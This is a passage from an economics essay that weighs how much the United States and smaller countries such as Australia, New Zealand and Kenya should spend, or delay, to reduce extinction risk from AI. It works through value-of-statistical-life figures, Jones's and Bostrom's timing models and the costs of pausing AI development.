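2. NASA's work since 2015 has perhaps halved that risk, which over ten years is a cut of 1.2 in 100,000.
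3. Across 340 million Americans, the cut prevents about 4,100 expected deaths.
4. The program has cost $3 billion, on a generous estimate, so the country paid about $0.75 million per life.

Jones values a life lost a decade from now at $7.5 million. Judging by Chevalier's figures, the government acts as if an American life were worth a tenth of that.

But the calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed all 340 million Americans. If such a strike killed a million people, halving the risk would prevent about 5 expected deaths over the decade, not 1,700. If we leave out the city strikes, the program prevents about 2,400 expected deaths and the implied value rises to $1.2 million.

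This correction also makes the result depend almost entirely on asteroids large enough to end civilization, and NASA has not shown that it can deflect one. Its 2022 test, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), changed the path of an asteroid big enough to destroy a city. Chevalier describes the halving as a back-of-the-envelope guess. The implied value is very sensitive to it:

| What the $3 billion achieved | Implied value of an American life |
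|---|---|
| Halved both risks, and a city strike kills everyone (Chevalier) | $0.75 million |
| Halved both risks, and a city strike kills 1 million | $1.2 million |
| Cut the risk from the largest asteroids by a tenth | $6.2 million |
| Halved only the risk of city strikes that kill 1 million | $600 million |

Some choices have the opposite effect. Chevalier treats the reduction in risk as permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting thirty years would divide each figure by three, except for the cost of watching for asteroids.

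A low price also doesn't show that buyers would refuse to pay more. Chevalier addresses this by assuming constant returns, meaning that each further dollar reduces the risk as much as the last. A government that valued lives at $7.5 million should then have kept spending. If each further reduction costs more, stopping may be reasonable. Once the risk has been halved, halving it again would save about 1,200 expected American lives, worth $9 billion at Jones's value, so the United States should stop if the second halving costs more than that. Chevalier accepts that diminishing returns would raise the implied value but still thinks spending is probably low by the standard of the VSL.

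If it is low, there are at least two possible explanations. People may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, and Chevalier notes that philosophers don't all agree that extinction is bad. Or people may be willing to pay a lot to prevent extinction but be unable to judge such small probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians to spend more. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because the public has no good way of checking whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

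The available evidence slightly favors the second explanation. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. People who considered extinction unimportant would probably not answer that way, although respondents weren't asked to pay for anything. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States and has a VSL about half as large, so it falls short by a similar proportion. Other countries spend almost nothing, which would make sense if governments were leaving the job to one another and is weak evidence of how much their citizens want to survive.

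Even if we accept the $1.2 million figure, it does not rule out spending on AI. At that value, the $10 billion AI program breaks even with a reduction in extinction risk as small as about 1 in 41,000. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package is worth only about $218 billion before discounting if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, their cautious estimate. Its benefits exceed its cost if the cut is 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic.

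### Valuing years of healthy life

Health economists usually value years of healthy life instead of whole lives, so a treatment that adds ten healthy years counts for twice as much as one that adds five. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley repeat their calculation using life-years. A catastrophe that killed every American in 2033 would destroy about 14.6 billion life-years, or roughly 44 per person. At $100,000 per healthy year, and with their other cautious inputs unchanged, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion cost.

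American researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 per healthy year. Using it would halve the benefit to $206 billion, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. Even with a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be only about $300 billion. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it since it became popular in the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and growth since then gives more than $100,000. They think the £20,000 to £30,000 range recommended by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has similar problems. *The Black Hole Case* cites a 2009 estimate of about $129,000, based on the cost-effectiveness of kidney dialysis, which would raise the package's benefit to about $530 billion.

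Shulman and Thornley are right that $50,000 is out of date, but the check shows that the package has little margin on their cautious assumptions. They believe many of its parts would pass even at $50,000, though they don't say which. The AI program could be one of them. At that threshold, it breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 5 in 100,000. If the risk from AI is about 1% per decade, as Ord's estimate implies, the program would have to eliminate roughly 1/200 of that risk.

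### Cheaper ways to save lives

Some critics object that a government willing to pay $10 million per life is wasting money, because effective charities can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. The same money would save 2,000 times as many people, with much more certainty.

A domestic-only test leaves this out, which a reader may well see as a reason to reject the test. But anyone who counts foreigners when they benefit from malaria nets also has to count them when they benefit from a lower risk of extinction. With all 8.2 billion people included, a $10 billion AI program saves lives for less than $5,000 each if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.024 percentage points, or 1 in 4,100. That is a demanding target, about 2% of the risk on Ord's figures. Someone who cares equally about everyone and doubts that AI research would achieve it should give to the charities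 first. But the charities could not absorb unlimited money at $5,000 per life, so this comparison is a better guide for the next million dollars than for a national budget.

The objection is harder to dismiss when the lives that could be saved for less money are American. In principle, a government should fund every program that costs less than the VSL per life saved, so a cheap program is no reason to reject a more expensive one that also meets that test. In practice, budgets are limited. If Congress will only spend a fixed sum on saving lives, it should start with the programs that save the most lives per dollar, and AI safety has to compete with other programs for that money.

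Suppose the best unfunded alternative would save American lives at $1 million each. To match it, the $10 billion AI program would have to save 10,000 expected American lives, which means cutting the risk of extinction by about 1 in 34,000. This is 13 times the cut required at the full VSL, but only about 1/360 of the AI risk on Ord's figures. The $400 billion package would cost about $2.2 million per expected life saved if it cut the risk by 0.1pp, which is more than the alternative. If it cut the risk by 0.5pp, it would cost about $440,000 per life, which is less. Shulman and Thornley say their package would save lives more cheaply than many transportation and environmental rules. This is a good reason to move money from expensive safety measures to cheaper ones, but it doesn't show that the package is the best use of the next $400 billion.

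### What the sum of deaths leaves out

The VSL could also understate how bad extinction would be. It comes from people who expect others to outlive them, and who tolerate risks to their own lives partly because their children will inherit. Martin and Pindyck include this in their model by giving some value to a dead person's wealth, since it passes to other people, but after extinction nobody would be left to inherit it.

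*The Economics of p(doom)* makes the related argument that people may accept risks to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept a risk to everyone, because a family or a species can recover from individual deaths by having more children. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the loss of many lives must cost society at least as much as the same number of single deaths, so the sum of the individual values would be a minimum. This contradicts the idea that people value extinction at less than the sum, but it is a claim about how society ought to count deaths, which asteroid budgets can't settle.

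The largest omission is people who haven't been born yet. In a VSL calculation, a disaster that kills 99% of Americans is 99% as bad as one that kills them all, even though survivors of the first could have descendants. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* points out that market estimates of the VSL don't reflect the preferences of children or future generations, who can't take risky jobs for higher pay. In one of Jones's scenarios, counting just one future generation triples the value of survival. Leaving out future generations therefore understates the domestic benefit of preventing extinction, unless Americans don't care at all whether the country has a next generation.

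## Does the answer hold for smaller and poorer countries?

A dollar of AI safety research lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount whoever pays for it, but the domestic benefit depends on how many people live in the paying country and how highly its government values their lives. New Zealand has about 1/64 of America's population, and its official value of a statistical life is less than half as large, so the same reduction in risk is worth about 1/146 as much to New Zealand as to America.

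### Six countries compared

The table shows what each country would gain if the risk of extinction fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the smallest reduction in risk that would justify that country paying for a $10 billion program by itself. Like the earlier American figures, these are undiscounted.

| Country | Population | VSL (US dollars) | Value of a 0.1pp cut | Break-even cut for $10 billion |
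|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $13 million | $4.4 trillion | 0.00023pp (1 in 442,000) |
| China | 1.4 billion | $2.0 million (scaled) | $2.8 trillion | 0.00036pp (1 in 280,000) |
| United Kingdom | 69 million | $3.0 million | $207 billion | 0.0048pp (1 in 21,000) |
| Australia | 28 million | $3.8 million | $106 billion | 0.0094pp (1 in 10,600) |
| New Zealand | 5.3 million | $5.7 million | $30 billion | 0.033pp (1 in 3,000) |
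| Kenya | 57 million | $0.35 million (scaled) | $20 billion | 0.05pp (1 in 2,000) |

The Australian figure comes from the A$5.9 million in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026). The British and New Zealand figures come from the official values collected in Abelson's *The value of life revisited* (2024). The UK Treasury's value was £2 million in 2020, which is updated for inflation, and New Zealand's is NZ$9.8 million. The conversions use round exchange rates of 65 US cents to the Australian dollar and 58 to the New Zealand dollar.

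For China and Kenya, the table scales down the American VSL of $13 million in proportion to GDP per head. This follows research cited by Abelson, which found that outside the United States the VSL rises slightly more than in proportion to income. A review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that it rises less than in proportion. Using the middle of the OECD's range would double Kenya's VSL and halve its break-even cut.

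If the VSL is proportional to income, then population times VSL is proportional to GDP. China is much poorer per person than the United States, but its economy is about two-thirds as large, so its government has almost as strong a selfish reason to pay for safety. Kenya has ten times as many people as New Zealand but gains less from the same reduction in risk because its economy is smaller.

Official VSLs also differ for reasons unrelated to income. Abelson calculates that higher American incomes justify a VSL only about 25% above Australia's, but the official American figure is more than three times as high. Much of the remaining gap arises because American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while Australia and Europe rely more on surveys, which usually give lower values. Abelson also thinks many wage studies overstate the VSL by using pay before tax.

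New Zealand's official VSL was NZ$4.7 million in 2017 and roughly doubled after a new survey. Researchers had found that people struggled with tiny personal risks, so they asked respondents to choose between national investment programs that would leave different numbers of people dead or injured. The answers probably included some concern for other people's safety. This may suit a national program better, but New Zealand's VSL is now about 50% higher than Australia's largely because the researchers asked a different question.

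Estimates for a single country vary just as much. A recent Australian survey of road users found a VSL of A$1.86 million, while Viscusi, in *Pricing Lives*, adjusted the American figure for income and got A$10 million. For Australia to break even, the $10 billion program would have to cut the risk by 1 in 3,400 at the lower VSL, or 1 in 18,000 at the higher one. Even the smaller cut is about 25 times as large as the one the United States would need.

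If AI carries a roughly 1% risk of catastrophe per decade, as Ord estimates, the program would have to remove about a hundredth of that risk to be worthwhile for Australia alone, and about a thirtieth for New Zealand. It would cost about 4% of a year's GDP in New Zealand and 7% in Kenya, while the same sum is 0.03% of GDP in the United States.

A more serious objection for Kenya is that its government could save its own citizens by funding the health programs that save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $10 billion would save 2 million Kenyans, if there were enough such programs to absorb the money. To match this, the AI program would have to cut the risk of extinction by 3.5 percentage points, more than three times the whole risk on Ord's figures. Even a $1 million contribution would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 285,000. A poor country that can save its own people this cheaply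 should usually fund those programs first.

### Scaling Jones's budget to a smaller economy

Chevalier suggests extending Jones's model to the world by having each government spend in proportion to its GDP. If every country did so, the total would be nearly four times what the United States could raise alone. But a domestic-only analysis is about what one country should do with its own money, and in the model a small economy acting alone gets very little benefit from what it spends.

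Suppose a country's GDP is a fraction g of America's. When its people give up 1% of their income, they lose as much well-being as Americans who do the same, but they raise only g times as much money and so buy only about g times as much safety. Jones doesn't do this calculation, but putting g into his condition for zero spending gives:

**g · ξ · T · WTP < 1**

With Jones's main inputs, the last three terms multiply to 3, so a country should spend nothing if its economy is less than a third the size of America's. This version slightly understates how much the first dollars achieve, because it uses ξ (0.5) where his exact condition uses −ln(1 − ξ) (0.69). The exact condition raises the product to about 4.2 and lowers the cutoff to about a quarter of the size of America's economy.

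China and the European Union, each with about two-thirds of America's GDP, exceed both versions of the threshold. No other single country does. Germany's economy is about a sixth the size of America's, Japan's and India's are about a seventh, and Britain's is about an eighth. Germany and Japan together would exceed the lower threshold, but all of Africa, at about a tenth of America's GDP, would not.

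Those cutoffs don't correct an apparent mistake in Jones's units, which compares one year's cost with ten years' safety. With the correction, an economy facing a 1% risk should spend something only if it is more than about 2.4 times the size of America's. The United States, China and the European Union would fall just short of that size even acting together, but the world as a whole would exceed it.

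A higher initial risk makes spending worthwhile for smaller economies. This is the lowest risk at which each should spend anything alone, with Jones's other inputs unchanged:

| Economy | GDP relative to the US | Jones's model as published | With ten years' costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| China or the European Union | about 2/3 | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| United Kingdom | about 1/8 | 1.9% | 19% |
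| Australia | about 6% | 4% | 39% |
| New Zealand | about 0.8% | 28% | never |
| Kenya | about 0.5% | 52% | never |

At 5%, the lower survey median, the corrected model justifies some spending by the United States, China and the European Union, and none by the others.

The table assumes that people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of their income as Americans do. The official British and Australian VSLs are only about 40% as high relative to income, so using them would raise those countries' thresholds further. The table also assumes that nobody else spends anything. Others do, and if they have already funded the best projects, another government's money will achieve less. On the other hand, researchers cost less in poorer countries, so comparing economies at market exchange rates may understate how much research a country like India could buy.

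Small budgets again look better on Jones's simpler assumption, that each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Suppose the world spends $2 billion a year and the risk is 1%. Spending 1% more for ten years costs $200 million and lowers the risk by one in a million. That reduction is worth $4.4 billion to the United States, $2.8 billion to China and $207 million to Britain, so Britain would just break even if it paid the full $200 million. On the same terms, Australia would gain $106 million, or 53 cents for each dollar spent, and New Zealand would gain 15 cents per dollar.

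So even on the more optimistic curve, self-interest alone wouldn't justify Australia funding average safety research if the risk is 1%. The projects would have to be about twice as good as average. At a 5% risk, average projects would be worth funding for Australia but still not for New Zealand.

### What New Zealanders and Australians have calculated

Some of the first work on what a small country should pay came from New Zealand. Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, supposed that there was a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next year. They valued a year of life at NZ$45,000, roughly GDP per head. Looking 1,000 years ahead and discounting at 1% a year, they counted 585 million New Zealand life-years at stake:

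**0.1% × 585 million × NZ$45,000 = NZ$26 billion**

Researchers concluded that it would be rational for New Zealand to spend up to about an eighth of a year's GDP to eliminate the risk, though working with other countries could greatly reduce the cost.

Almost nine-tenths of the NZ$26 billion comes from counting people not yet born. The calculation is limited to New Zealand, but it includes a thousand years of descendants, whom the VSL calculations leave out. Boyd and Wilson treat including them as a choice for the public. They want surveys, citizen juries and *hui* (Māori assemblies) to find out whether New Zealanders care about future generations and how heavily they would discount them.

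If only living people are counted, their inputs give NZ$3.2 billion. That seems too low, because it allows each living New Zealander only about 15 more years. Shulman and Thornley's figures give the average American about 44, and a 1% discount rate would cut that by only about a quarter. Using 33 discounted years per person raises the total to about NZ$7 billion. At the current official VSL, the same cut in risk would be worth NZ$52 billion to New Zealanders alive today, so how lives are valued matters about as much here as how future generations are treated.

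Like Jones's $100,000 per person, these sums are for removing the whole risk, which no program New Zealand could run alone would do.

*Mapping Australia's Risk Landscape*, a 2025 preprint by Graham, Boyd, Sadler and Noetel, compares global catastrophes with more familiar hazards. It puts Australia's losses at about US$4.45 billion from pandemic risk and US$3.58 billion from nuclear war risk, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*. If these are expected annual losses, reducing pandemic risk by 1% would be worth about US$45 million a year to Australia. That would justify a serious national program, but not a $10 billion one.

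Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity that works on existential risk, made a similar comparison in a submission to the Department of Home Affairs. It multiplied the frequency of each hazard by its likely death toll:

| Hazard | Expected Australian deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Cyclones | 4.3 |
| Bushfires | 7.5 |
| Floods | 16 |
| Heatwaves | 20 |
| Famine after a huge volcanic eruption | 42 |
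| Pandemics | 190 |
| Nuclear war | 7,000 to 156,000 |

The charity calls this the crudest possible sketch and hopes it is right to within a factor of ten. The range for nuclear war depends heavily on guesses. The upper figure uses a 1% yearly chance of war and assumes Australians would die at the same rate as everyone else. The lower figure uses about 0.1% and allows for Australia's remoteness.

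The same method works for AI, which the sketch does not cover. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.03% chance that AI causes extinction by 2050. Spread evenly over the period, that risk amounts to about 300 expected Australian deaths a year, more than the sketch's figure for pandemics. Even this low probability therefore implies an expected death toll far above that of fires and floods, on which Australian governments already spend heavily.

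Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made the case in a May lecture, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh argues that societies spend too little on survival because whoever pays for a safeguard gets only a small part of its benefit. Most of the rest goes to other countries and to people not yet born. Companies also have stronger reasons to develop dangerous capabilities, which bring profits, than to develop defenses, which help their rivals too. Politicians, meanwhile, get little credit for preventing disasters.

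Leigh cites Jones's results as evidence that large spending makes sense even for people who ignore future generations, but doesn't rescale them for Australia, where 1% of GDP is about US$19 billion a year. Jones's main scenario justifies no spending by an economy of Australia's size acting alone, even before correcting the units. The lecture therefore supports large budgets for the world, or for a group of countries that agree to pay together, but not for Australia on domestic grounds.

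Leigh's practical advice for Australia is more modest. Leigh says a country of its size will probably have more influence if it excels in a narrow field, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or the evaluation of AI systems, than if it tries to do everything. This is sensible because unusually good research might be worth its cost to a small country, even though average research isn't.

### Cheap measures with leverage

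A small country may also be able to change what larger ones do. Suppose a $10 billion program would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. That would be worth about $1.1 billion to Australia, too little to justify funding the program alone. But spending $10 million on diplomacy to persuade other countries to fund it would break even for Australia if it raised the chance of funding by only about 1 percentage point. For the same spending, New Zealand would need an increase of about 3 points and Kenya about 5.

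Small countries have some experience of working with others to reduce global risks. Boyd and Wilson point to New Zealand's past campaigning for nuclear arms control, and think the country could contribute to global knowledge about how to prepare for existential threats. Australia and Kenya both belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members collaborate on research, testing and guidance. A government that develops a good test for dangerous capabilities can share it with every other member at little extra cost, and the test may then affect AI systems built abroad.

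Britain has made a larger investment of this kind, an extra $161 million for its AI Security Institute. The spending breaks even on British lives alone if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1.3 million. The institute might achieve that without solving alignment, by finding a dangerous flaw in a leading model before its developer releases it, or by persuading larger countries to adopt better tests.

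This argument is weakened by the fact that influence is even harder to measure than research. Every country at a negotiation can claim to have been decisive, and if ten governments each take credit for the same agreement, they will count its benefits ten times in their cost-benefit analyses. A finance ministry should ask what would have happened if its diplomats had stayed at home. For most meetings, the outcome would probably have been the same. But a measure that costs $10 million can be worth trying even if it fails most of the time.

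Plans cost even less. Good Ancestors estimates that Australia could write and regularly rehearse a plan for one type of catastrophe for less than A$1 million a year, while a single flood levee can cost more than A$100 million. At the official value of a statistical life, a plan that costs A$1 million a year pays for itself if it saves, in expectation, one life every six years.

The charity also notes that if Tasmania wrote such a plan and counted only Tasmanians, it would miss 98% of the benefit. Australia is in much the same position in the world, with about 1.6% of world GDP. If governments value lives in proportion to income, about 98% of the benefit of any reduction in extinction risk that Australia buys goes to other countries. Australia's national government can pay for Tasmania's plan, and Good Ancestors wants it to favor state projects that help people in other states, but the world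 has no equivalent government to pay for Australia's.

### Protection that stays at home

All this applies to measures that lower a worldwide risk, such as extinction, where a country like New Zealand cannot reserve the benefit for its own citizens. A country can also prepare to survive a disaster, and most of that benefit stays at home. Chevalier points out that during Covid-19, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

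Such preparations also cost less in a smaller country, because 5 million people need fewer masks than 340 million, so New Zealand's small size is no longer a disadvantage. Suppose a country spends $20 per person on stockpiles, cleaner indoor air and backup supplies, and this would halve the deaths in a disaster that would otherwise kill 1% of its people. The benefits cover the cost if the chance of such a disaster is at least 0.03% in the United States, 0.07% in New Zealand and 0.1% in Australia.

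The case is still weaker for poor countries. Kenya would break even if the chance of disaster were about 1.1%, although some of the measures would cost less there. At a 2% chance, the spending would save Kenyan lives for about $200,000 each, which is below the scaled value of a statistical life but 40 times what the best health programs spend to save a life.

Many of these measures would be useful even if AI never caused a disaster. Good Ancestors gives the example of improving indoor air quality. Smoke from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires killed an estimated 417 people, compared with 34 killed by the fires themselves. Filters that remove smoke also remove airborne germs, including any designed with the help of AI. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes ways to measure how well a society could cope with advanced AI, uses Australia as an example and finds obvious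 gaps. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. It also doesn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. A screening rule would cost far less than new hospitals and would also protect foreigners.

Governments have mostly neglected this kind of preparation. Australia's federal government spent A$24.5 billion on disasters between 2005 and 2022, 98% of it on relief and recovery, according to The Strategist's *Burying its head in the sand, Australia is worryingly complacent*. When New Zealand published a draft briefing on long-term hazards in August 2025, the Public Health Communication Centre welcomed its emphasis on prevention but thought it gave too little weight to global catastrophes, including those from AI and nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson, in *Assumptions, uncertainty,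 and catastrophic/existential risk*, find that national risk assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks, and governments are unlikely to calculate the value of protection from hazards they have never listed.

Resilience only helps if somebody survives, though. If AI systems took control of the world and set out to kill everyone, a stockpile of masks or fuel would at best delay the deaths. For that kind of catastrophe, a small country's only useful spending is on prevention, which is the hardest spending to justify by the benefits to its own citizens.

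Some disasters fall between these cases. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter might kill most people elsewhere but spare an island that could close its borders and feed itself. Preparing for such a disaster could save most of a country's own people and might also prevent human extinction. But the island would have to manage without trade. ScienceAlert reports on a review that found researchers identified Australia more often than any other country as resilient to global catastrophes, yet Australia still depends on imports for fuel, medicine and fertilizer.

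A country that could protect its own people from a catastrophe would also gain less from efforts abroad to prevent it. If Australia could bring most of its people through a nuclear winter, preventing one would save fewer Australian lives, so an analysis that counts only Australians would support less spending on prevention. Australia would still gain as much as before from preventing extinction by AI.

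## Does the answer survive when the measure delays AI or other countries do not follow?

The calculations so far count only the money spent. A law that slows AI down also deprives citizens of the benefits AI would have brought in the meantime, such as higher incomes and earlier cures. A domestic-only analysis has to count these losses because they fall on the same people whose lives it counts. Many measures involve both spending and delay. If a rule makes companies test each new model for a month before release, the country pays for the testing and also loses a month of the model's benefits, which could be worth far more than the testing costs.

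### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, people choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. They should keep running it as long as:

**v(c) < g ÷ δ**

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and he takes yearly consumption to be about $40,000 per person. If AI brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10, which is more than 6, so Americans should use AI. At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side is 5, so they should never use it. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

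When to stop depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer, since rich people gain less from another dollar and have more to lose by dying. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a total risk of 4%.

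In his second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk arrives immediately. This is the highest risk it should accept:

| What AI does if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and half as many deaths | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption, and half as many deaths | 95% | 30% | 27% |

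The column for γ = 2 is easy to reconstruct. In the model's units, a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6, and a year with unlimited wealth is worth only 7. The discounted total over all future years is 325 without AI and about 342 with 10% growth. That gain of about 5% justifies an extinction risk of at most 4.9%. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the total rises to 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Lower mortality has the larger effect because it adds years of life, which are what extinction would take away, whereas extra income adds little to the value of each year.

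Population size cancels out of these formulas, so a government that counts only Americans gets the same cutoffs as one that counts everyone, if Americans share equally in the danger and the gains. Jones includes people born later, but the figures would be the same for a society that ignored them and discounted its own future at 1% a year.

To an economist, this suggests that a permanent ban on advanced AI could fail a cost-benefit test even at a high risk. Both medians from the survey of AI researchers, 5% and 10%, are far below the 29% cutoff. But the cutoff is that high only if AI halves the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If AI only makes people richer, a 5% risk is slightly above the cutoff.

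Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, points out that the first model also assumes no growth without AI. In the case where this assumption matters most, allowing ordinary growth of 2% a year cuts the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Neither of Jones's models lets people wait for AI to become safer, although he notes that waiting might be the best choice.

### Bostrom's argument for a short wait

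The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade people to take extinction risk seriously, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long delays in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would usually be bad for people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, but with it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these figures, if the only choices are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

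Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk, because waiting might reduce it. His basic timing model balances the falling risk against the people who die while they wait. The best delay, in years, is:

**t\* = ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r**

p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. If it starts at 5%, people should launch immediately, because each year of waiting would make the launch only slightly safer.

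In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work goes fastest just after developers have built the system, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and pausing for some months or a few years before using the system widely. Discounting future years makes the best delay longer in his simpler models, and so would a breakthrough in slowing aging that didn't need superintelligence.

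The death rate in Bostrom's basic model is too high for judging short delays. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people alive are not close to death. At a starting risk of 5%, a short delay is worthwhile under his formula only if it lowers the risk by at least 2.3 percentage points a year. Using America's actual death rate of about 0.9% reduces that threshold to roughly 0.8 points. Even the lower threshold assumes that AI would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived.

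Critics mostly objected to what Bostrom leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that people care about things beyond the length and quality of their own lives, such as what happens to future generations. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No single government could obtain that consent, but it could find out what its own citizens want. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is partial evidence of this, since it reflects risks that people chose to accept, but those risks were tiny.

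In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live longer, which favors an earlier launch. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people, and that they care relatively little about foreigners. If that is right, Bostrom's argument is more relevant to a domestic-only test than to the longtermist case for caution.

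Another commenter worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using AI to dominate everyone else forever. Neither Bostrom's life-years nor the VSL accounts for such outcomes, and including them would lower the risk worth taking.

### What a one-year delay has to achieve

The US government can make a simpler estimate from the number of Americans who die each year, about 3 million. If it delays advanced AI by one year, and the AI would have prevented a tenth of that year's deaths, 300,000 more Americans die, or 0.088% of the population. To save as many lives as are lost, the delay has to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. The dollar value of a life doesn't affect this result, because the losses and the gains are both counted in lives.

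Counting life-years instead of lives lowers the risk reduction needed to justify the delay, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old. Suppose the people whom earlier AI would save would live another 12 years on average. The delay would then lose 3.6 million life-years. Extinction would lose about 15 billion, or 44 for each American, so the delay would have to cut the risk by only 0.024 percentage points. This adjustment is wrong if AI would stop aging. An 80-year-old saved by such an AI could expect as many more years as a 20-year-old, so the required reduction would return to 0.09 percentage points.

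The delay might also cost 1% of a year's GDP, or $310 billion. At $13 million per life, that is equivalent to about 24,000 deaths and adds 0.007pp. The table gives the break-even cut in extinction risk for different assumptions about medical benefits:

| Share of a year's deaths AI would prevent | Lives only | Life-years only | Lives and 1% of GDP | Life-years and 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
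| 1% | 0.009pp | 0.002pp | 0.016pp | 0.009pp |
| 10% | 0.088pp | 0.024pp | 0.095pp | 0.031pp |
| 50% | 0.44pp | 0.12pp | 0.45pp | 0.13pp |

The GDP loss is small here because it lasts only one year. But postponing a period of faster growth can leave a country poorer for decades. If GDP were 1% lower for 30 years, the loss would be about $6 trillion at a 3% discount rate, and the delay would need to cut the risk by another 0.14 percentage points to make up for it.

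Jones did not use his second model to study delays, but its formulas can be adapted to do so, and they require a larger cut in risk for the same reason. With γ at 2 and a 1% risk of extinction, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.18pp when AI only speeds up growth, or 0.64pp when it also halves deaths. The second figure is fairly close to the 0.45pp in the table's last row, and most of the difference comes from lost growth.

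If we use the middle row and count lives and GDP, a one-year delay breaks even only if it reduces the risk about 400 times as much as the $10 billion AI program does. That means removing about a fiftieth of the risk if the risk of extinction is 5%, and almost a tenth if it is 1%. At the superforecasters' 0.03%, eliminating the risk entirely would not be enough to break even. People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore agree on funding research and still reasonably disagree about slowing AI down.

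We can only guess how much safer a year's delay would make AI, and in Bostrom's models the benefit depends heavily on when the delay comes. Researchers may learn little from a delay that comes before they have the dangerous system. Houlden considered a six-month pause that would lower the yearly risk from AI by 5% or 10%, and found that it reduced welfare in most cases. But the calculation of the best pause length contained a coding error, and the corrected version favors pausing in more cases.

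The medical harm from a delay is also uncertain. Bostrom expects new treatments would need long clinical trials, so AI might prevent few deaths in its first years. A one-year delay could still postpone every later cure by a year, unless the trials are what limits progress. The harm would also be smaller if the government delayed only the most powerful systems and let drug researchers keep using existing ones.

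### The danger of a badly designed restriction

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Regulators could make companies fill in forms that slow useful products and do nothing about the real danger. An exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian companies into the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly when the pause ends.

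A temporary pause could also become permanent. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2, losing AI forever is about as bad as a 29% chance of extinction if AI would have halved deaths, or a 5% chance if it would only have raised growth. A 1% chance that a one-year pause never ends is then as bad as adding 0.29 or 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk. The larger figure is about three times the break-even for the delay itself. An expiry date that politicians would respect could therefore matter more than whether the pause lasts ten months or twelve.

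*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions a different part of the case for restrictions, the claim that the possibility of extinction justifies judging AI by different standards from housing, medicine or war. This is a fair challenge to arguments that rest on vast numbers of future people. It has little force against the delay example, which counts an expected death from AI the same as an expected death from disease. Whether a delay passes a cost-benefit test on those terms depends on the probabilities.

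### When other countries carry on

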